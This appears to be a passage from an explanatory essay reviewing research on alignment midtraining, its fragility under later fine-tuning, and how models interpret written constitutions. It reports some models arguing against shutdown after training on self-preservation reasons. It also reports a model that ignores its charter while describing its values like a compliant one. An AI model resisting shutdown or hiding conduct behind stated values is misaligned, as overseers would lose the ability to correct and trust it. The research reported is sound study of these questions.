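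Richer reasons produced a similar pattern. A model trained on answers that explained why animal suffering matters showed more concern for animals in new conversations than one trained on answers that made the same recommendations for practical reasons. Training on explicit reasons for self-preservation likewise made a model argue harder against being shut down. The method therefore seems to strengthen whatever values the reasons express, good or bad.

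De la Fuente and Conmy also took two of the models that Li and colleagues had released and trained them further on ordinary tasks unrelated to the spec, and the misaligned behaviour came back. At the worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement and the one with midtraining had lost 39%, so midtraining made the values last longer but not permanently. Each model was trained only once, so the exact figures could easily change.

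A larger test was less favourable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew that the charter prioritised was also the cheapest.

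When following the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the same fine-tuning, a model midtrained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This confirms the main result of *Model Spec Midtraining* on a larger model and in a different setting.

But the effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with cases where the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Vague wording didn't cause this, because the charter determines a single crew whenever any crew qualifies. The model arguably generalised sensibly, since the 164 new examples were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. But this is still a problem for developers, whose training data are bound to contain some examples that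 conflict with the spec.

The two versions of the model were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Both could describe the charter, and their answers favored following rules over making a profit about equally often. Asking them about their values would not have revealed that one of them usually ignored the charter.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would apply rules they had only read about. They fine-tuned them on examples that always followed the charter but never required two of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time with midtraining and 19% without it. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when they removed worked examples of these clauses from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions. In a separate test with an invented programming language, models became less likely, as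 fine-tuning went on, to follow rules missing from the fine-tuning examples.

The effect of midtraining also depended on the type of later training. For a Gemma 4 model, midtraining raised the rate of following the charter by 34% after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew.

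These experiments also have limits. Most conditions had only one training run, the dispatch task is much simpler than most moral decisions, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies probably have better methods than the public ones they used. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, had similar results. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later training in reasoning, and that midtraining did not clearly improve performance on more realistic tests.

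Reinforcement learning alone may produce broad improvements if it rewards the right behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data, and that the improvements persisted when people or programs tried to provoke bad behaviour. This is again a company's account of its own models.

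### What the words leave open

Even if training works perfectly and a system always tries to follow its constitution, it still has to decide what the document means in a particular case. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests this with questions based on the articles of a constitution that the system cannot see while it answers. In a question based on an article against manipulation, the system has to choose how to promote composting. One option is a door tag that tells households not to be the only one on the block that doesn't compost. This looks like friendly encouragement, but it relies on shame. The correct option gives people data about what composting achieves and lets them decide.

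The researchers kept revised questions only if a model that had never trained on their constitution could answer them. This ensures the answers follow from some general principle, not just from the wording of one document. It also means a system can do well using what it already learned about manipulation from ordinary text. A written value takes much of its meaning from that earlier learning, so mistakes and prejudices in that text can affect how the system applies even a well-written principle.

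Conflicts between principles leave more room for interpretation. In one of Anthropic's training conversations, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and attackers are exploiting the delay caused by waiting for approval. The company set that limit after an automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to recommend a number and suggests allowing faster responses for actions that are easy to reverse. That is reasonable advice, but someone else who valued both safety and human oversight could have recommended a limit of 20%.

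Thousands of such conversations teach the model how to settle conflicts that the constitution leaves open, much as court decisions settle the meaning of a law. Claude wrote the answers in these conversations and then revised them to fit the constitution. Later models therefore learn much of their interpretation of the human-written principles from an earlier model.

Designers could read the trade-off from an explicit value function, just as the cleaning robot's scores showed that it would accept up to a 1% risk of injury. If the value were written as "needless risk" instead, they could find the robot's limit only by testing its behaviour in many situations.
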